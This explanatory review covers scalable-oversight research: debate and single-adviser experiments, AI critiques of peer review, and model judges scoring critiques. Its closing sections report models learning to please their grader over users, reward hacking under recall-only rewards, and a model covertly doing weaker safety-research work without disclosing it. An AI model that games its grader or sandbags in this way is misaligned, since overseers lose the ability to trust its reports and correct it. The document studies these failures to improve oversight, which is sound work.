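2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and gave a new estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.
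3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's own answers | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answers | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answers and research points | 73% |
| People with no AI help | 73% |

The research points did not help participants overall, or on the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Experts thought only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those given research points did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second group, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could spend longer on their research.

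Researching the questions made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. People may have checked a few of GPT-4's supporting claims, found that they were true and trusted its conclusion more. Another possible explanation is that online sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. The study also had a group without AI help, but it included only ten people and was not part of the randomised experiment. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and its two worst scored 50% and 58%.

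Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot, which can outperform the chatbot only while people know things it doesn't.

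Someone who asks a model whether it is safe could be biased before reading its answer, because the answer is easy to guess. Knowing that a model is usually right could also bias an overseer, and this is harder to prevent than a reviewer's bias about an author, whose name a journal can hide.

### An adviser who argues for the wrong answer

Some experiments have tested misleading advice by randomly assigning an AI adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Researchers call this "consultancy" and often compare it with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each debater can criticise the other's argument, so a judge who reads a misleading argument also reads a reply to it.

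Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether statements about the disease were true. One statement was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Participants gave an initial answer, exchanged messages over three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

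| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine groups that Rahman and colleagues list separately. A wrong adviser hurt slightly more than a right one helped. Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it.

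Debate helped mainly by keeping people from switching from right answers to wrong ones. Among people with mainstream beliefs, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. These people were 15 percentage points more accurate after debates. Among sceptics, the difference in accuracy was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

However, few people would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. If people had responded to each argument in the same way, an adviser that was right on 75% of the claims would have led them to about 72% accuracy (0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%), slightly better than debate. On these figures, debate is better only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. Recchia and colleagues, writing in the same year, knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern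 AI adviser that chose its own answer.

But average accuracy can hide rare, serious mistakes. If an adviser is right about ordinary claims but wrong about its own safety, an overseer may reasonably prefer a method that makes those mistakes easier to catch, even if its average accuracy is slightly lower.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a later experiment, where the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, debate did better than a single adviser.

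Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with any privileged information, debated ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. In each debate, each side made three statements of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate.

The researchers chose questions for which a mistaken general belief would suggest a wrong answer. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably guess that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when the policy actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with the mistaken belief about their topic.

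| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

A debate significantly improved accuracy, but a single adviser did not. However, the debate group started ten points lower, partly by chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages suggest that the debate group had 92 people and the adviser group 80. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the debate group's final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from random guessing. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, with an interval from −6 to 24.

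Weighted voting gave the best result. Here too, the debates always included an argument for the wrong answer. The questions in the second row tested whether people had corrected the underlying belief or only the answer they had read about. For example, after a debate about aviation policy, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to these questions, but the increase was not significant.

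### People and AI checking each other's reviews

A person could also check an AI critique and use it to judge a paper. People may still catch mistakes by models that outperform them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used exams on which the models did better than the human participants. When critiquing AI answers, people were nonetheless more accurate than the models in three of four comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points. The comparisons may involve as few as 64 judgements each, so these differences could be due to chance.

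In October 2026, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* described a test of mutual supervision between people and AI. The test covered only one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025 after four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10.

In the first part, ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without giving a score. Four researchers read the critique, consulted the paper if they wished, and then scored the paper. In the second part, ChatGPT read the four original reviews without their scores, estimated the score each review implied, and looked for problems in them.

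| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| People reading the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| ChatGPT reading each original review | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| ChatGPT reading its own critique | 8 |

Only two of the four people had looked at the paper. All four found the task easier than writing an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth worried that the AI critique might be biased.

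The four people's scores were closer together than the original reviewers' scores. The researchers suggest that a long, detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone near the acceptance threshold. The earlier anchoring trial tested whether reviewers stick to their own first scores, which is a different effect. Because all four read the same critique, their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

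ChatGPT found fault with all four human reviews. It inferred a score of 6 from the review that had given the paper a 3, and called that review superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The researchers see such mismatches as a reason for an area chair to look more closely. But ChatGPT found no problems in its own critique and inferred a score of 8 from it, while the four people who read the same critique gave the paper 5 or 6. ChatGPT may have favoured its own writing, or it may just score generously. If it scores generously, a mismatch with a human score would be poor evidence of an unfair review.

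An experienced area chair read the results from both parts and rejected the paper, as ICLR had done. Nobody knows whether rejecting the paper was right, so this does not show that the process improved the decision. The test also included no deliberately misleading critique. A larger version could plant errors in some papers and false criticisms in some of the AI critiques. If people caught the planted errors but also repeated the false criticisms, the critiques would be leading people to list more flaws without necessarily improving their decisions.

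## AI models as judges of critiques

Rating criticisms by hand takes experts hundreds of hours, so developers who want to compare or train AI critics often have another model score the critiques. That model can compare a critique with a human-written one, rate it directly, or check whether the work improves when its author uses the critique to revise it. Model judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. But in one test, a model judge accepted over a third of the criticisms that two experts had both rejected.

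### What each scoring method rewards

Suppose human reviewers made four good criticisms of a paper and an AI critic makes five. Three match the human ones. The fourth is false but plausible, and the fifth is true but no human thought of it. A judge that compares the two lists gives the critic a precision of 60% (3 / 5) and a recall of 75% (3 / 4). Developers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

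F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 67%. It would have been 86% if the critic had left out the last two criticisms. One of them was true and the other false, but both lowered F1 by the same amount.

| Scoring method | False but plausible criticism | True criticism missing from the human list |
|---|---|---|
| Matching to the list | Lowers precision | Lowers precision equally |
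| Direct rating | Scores well if the judge believes it | Scores well if the judge recognises that it is true |
| Revising the work | Loses points only if the revision makes the work worse | Gains points only if the revision fixes the fault |

### Matching a critique to a person's reasons

Several research groups used matching in 2026 to train generative reward models. Such a model reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique of both and picks the better one. Developers then use its choices to train other models. They usually reward the reward model for picking the answer that people preferred, but with only two answers to choose from, it can easily pick the right one for a bad reason.

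*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models compared sets of short advertisements. A human expert gave four reasons for choosing the second set, including that the first set broke a 100-character limit and never named the product. Both models also chose the second set. o3 gave three of the expert's reasons, but o3-mini gave none and instead praised the second set for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

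The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the reasons that humans gave. Each model had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and each could match only one human reason. These rules stop a model from scoring well with a very long list or a single vague complaint.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained for this task. The paper counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so some of these critiques may have made different but valid points.

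Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a variation that treats unlisted criticisms differently. One model, trained on human critiques, lists the points that a good critique should cover. Another marks each point as correctly covered (*m*), missing (*u*) or misstated (*e*), and the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique that covers three of the four points on the list scores 86% on Keypoint-F1. It would still score 86% if it also made ten false criticisms, as long as none of them misstated a point on the list. Its ordinary F1 would fall to 35%. Keypoint-F1 therefore doesn't penalise criticisms that do not address a point on the list, whether they are true or false.

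### Rating critiques directly

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared matching with direct rating on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Accuracy of direct ratings | Accuracy when matching to the main human criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Matching worked better for every judge, presumably because the judge can see from the human critique what to look for. GPT-4o mini's direct ratings were much less accurate than chance, so it probably accepted nearly everything in a mostly flawed sample. If it accepted all 49 critiques, then 36 were flawed, and a judge that rejected them all would have been right 73% of the time, as often as Gemini.

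*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a larger test with newer models. Kim and colleagues had three models rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had each rated independently. The models could open the paper and its code and search the web. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the first scientist.

| Judge | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
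| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models are nearly as good as a second expert by this measure. But none of them reaches the 89% agreement on correctness that a judge would get by marking every criticism correct without reading it.

The 779 criticisms on which the two scientists agreed about correctness are more informative. Kim and colleagues report GPT-5.4's mistakes on these, which give the following totals:

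| | GPT-5.4 accepted | GPT-5.4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists accepted | 702 | 41 |
| Both scientists rejected | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected (36%). It rejected 64 criticisms, 41 of which both scientists had accepted. A developer who used these verdicts to train a critic would reward some false criticisms, and most of the criticisms they penalised would be sound.

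Kim and colleagues blame the mistaken rejections on a "partial-evidence trap", in which the model treats something in the paper that partly answers a criticism as a complete answer. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper to report its sample sizes "in a consistent manner". GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually reported them in the text, but both scientists thought the inconsistency was a fair complaint. The model was more likely to dismiss human criticisms this way than AI ones, which would give AI critics an unfair advantage in a comparison with human critics.

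### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues used a model judge to build PeerReview Bench, which scores AI reviewers on 78 papers. Its two measures combine direct rating with matching:

- Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge considers correct, highly significant and well supported.
- Recall is the share of the human reviewers' criticisms meeting the same standard, according to the scientists, that the AI reviewer also makes.

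A true criticism that no human made can therefore raise precision. So can a false one that convinces the judge. Neither affects recall.

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4, allowed up to 15 criticisms | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 7.4 |

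These scores describe the models as critics. The F1 scores of 41% to 51% are low mostly because of low recall, and don't mean that half of the models' criticisms are wrong. The first three reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, so if humans had made ten good criticisms of a paper, a reviewer could normally match no more than half. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's F1 by 17 points. A human might not have much better recall, since one human review covered only about a quarter of the criticisms in another.

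The precision figures may be too high. The scientists had earlier rated reviews by three of the models on the benchmark, using the same standard.

| AI reviewer | Met the standard, according to scientists | Precision on PeerReview Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark covers slightly fewer papers, and the reviews may not have been identical. But if the reviews were similar, the model judge was much more lenient towards GPT-5.2 than towards Gemini. The models came in the same order both times, but the gap between first and last grew from 10 percentage points to 36. One possible reason is that the judge favoured technical detail, since Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 is too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms when it acts as a judge.

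### Testing whether the work improves

A developer can also score a critique by its effect on the revised answer, without deciding whether each criticism is true. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The researchers ran this process 16 times per question and counted the question as solved if any final answer was right.

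To test whether critique quality mattered, they also reused one critique for all 16 answers. Where such critiques existed, the "best" was one that had preceded a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and the "worst" was one that had preceded a change from right to wrong.

| | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model answering alone | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| New critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
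| Best critique reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random critique reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the worst critiques eliminated the benefit. On the instruction-following tasks, however, even the worst critiques produced nearly four fifths of the improvement. The strong model may have improved simply because it had a chance to revise, which it didn't have when answering alone. A fairer measure would be

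value of a critique = P(right after revising with it) − P(right after revising without it)

A false criticism that the strong model ignored would then score about zero, and one that spoiled a good answer would score below zero.

Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct also makes the method look better than it is, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer. With a single attempt, critiques raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions, but from 61.6% to 72.1% on the instruction-following tasks. In another test, which used 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them increased the number a stronger model solved from 43 to 45.

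Jin and colleagues then trained strong models on the more useful critiques, so that they would answer as if they had read a critique. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and the critique seemed relevant. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end. The gain on instruction-following, from 61.6% to 68.7%, lasted better.

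This filter can let false criticisms through. If the original answer was right and the strong model ignored a false criticism of it, the revised answer would still be right, and only the relevance check could catch the false criticism. The filter also requires someone to know the right answer, which is often impossible on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

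A developer who doesn't trust one judge can use several. In the November 2026 audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models judged whether reviews had found the planted errors, and all three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 first-round verdicts.

If the models made independent mistakes, this would be very reassuring. Three judges that were each right 97.8% of the time would all be right on about 93.5% of verdicts (0.978³), and the majority would be wrong on about one in 700. But judges that share a blind spot would also agree unanimously on wrong verdicts.

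One of the researchers checked the verdicts on a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's decisions, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel said that a review had found the error and the researcher said it hadn't. That is 3.8% of the verdicts, far more than one in 700. These results suggest that the judges share a tendency to be generous, although the researcher could have been wrong about some of the five.

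The panel also had an easy task, because it only had to compare each review with a description of the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues also asked a similar panel to judge, without any such description, whether general criticisms of unaltered papers were justified. The correlation between pairs of judges fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.58.

Models can also agree closely on questions that divide experts. In the test by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models agreed on 85% to 89% of significance ratings, while the two scientists agreed on 60%. Each model agreed with each scientist on 54% to 65%. Adding more models to a panel would therefore make its significance ratings more consistent, but not necessarily closer to those of experts.

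### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can use a formula to correct the judge's overall results, but not to identify which verdicts are wrong. Kim and colleagues used this method to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism. They first tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of criticisms they had already labelled. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (96.8% specificity).

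If the true share of matching pairs is π, the judge will report

observed share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving this for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

π = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge reports that 10% of pairs match, the corrected share is

(0.100 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 8.1%

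The correction matters most when real matches are rare. For two human reviewers, the corrected share was 3.4%, so GPT-5.4 must have reported about 6%. Around half of those matches were probably false.

The result also depends heavily on a few test cases. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched three of the 94 pairs. An observed 10% would be corrected to 4.5% if it had wrongly matched six, and to 10.4% if it had wrongly matched one. Every pair in the test included at least one AI criticism, so the correction for two human reviewers assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on pairs of human criticisms.

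### Length bias and self-preference

Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that model judges can prefer longer text and text generated by the same model. Human evaluators at NeurIPS also preferred padded reviews. Matching should be less vulnerable to padding, because filler doesn't match anything on the human list. But it can still reward a critic for making too many criticisms, since each one is another chance to match. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding recall alone tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, so they used F1 instead.

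A developer could test a direct judge for length bias by repeating the NeurIPS trial with the judge in place of the human evaluators. This would be cheap because the judge can score thousands of original and padded critiques.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing each judge's verdicts on reviews by its own company's models with the other two judges' verdicts on the same reviews. On average, the judge from the same company was slightly less likely to credit a review with finding an error, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This is good evidence against self-preference on that task, though a judge has less room for favouritism when it only has to check whether a review mentions a known error. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain writing style.

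The evidence on direct ratings is less clear. GPT-5.4 agreed with the first scientist about correctness on 90.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 85.3% of all AI criticisms. Claude and Gemini agreed with the scientist slightly less often when they judged their own families. Kim and colleagues interpret these mixed results as uneven self-preference, but agreement isn't a good measure of self-preference. The scientists considered more of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct than the other models', so any judge that accepts most criticisms would agree with them more often about GPT-5.2. A better test would be whether a judge accepts a larger share of its own family's criticisms than experts do.

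### Training a critic to win the judge's approval

Unlike a human referee, an AI critic can be trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a reward, such as the judge's approval. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published evidence that such training can teach a model to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

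A critic trained on a judge's approval might likewise learn to write whatever the judge rewards, even if users want something else, though the study wasn't about critics. This would also undermine any correction based on the judge's past mistakes. Suppose 20% of a critic's criticisms are false, and the judge accepts 94.5% of sound criticisms and 36% of false ones, as GPT-5.4 did when the two scientists agreed.

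| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that are really sound | 80% | 80% |
| False criticisms that the judge accepts | 36% | 90% |
| All criticisms that the judge accepts | 83% | 94% |
| Estimated share sound, using the original error rates | 80% | 98% |

In this example, training only makes the false criticisms more convincing. The critic now appears almost perfect, although it is no more accurate than before.

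Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. Its predictions became less accurate as training changed the critiques, so they kept updating it with new comparisons to human critiques. A developer who relies on a fixed judge would need to keep measuring its error rates on new critiques, with experts deciding which criticisms are true.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for the right verdict made its reasons less like those of human experts. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the model gave 37% of the human reasons, up from 25%, and its verdicts were more accurate on two benchmarks. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, trained models on experts' critiques of video descriptions and got better results when the critiques were accurate, complete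 and constructive.

A critic could also perform worse by leaving out criticisms. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. A critic that did this might make only true criticisms, and a judge that rated only those criticisms would find nothing wrong. To discover the omissions, a developer would have to test the critic on work with known errors, preferably without making the test obvious.
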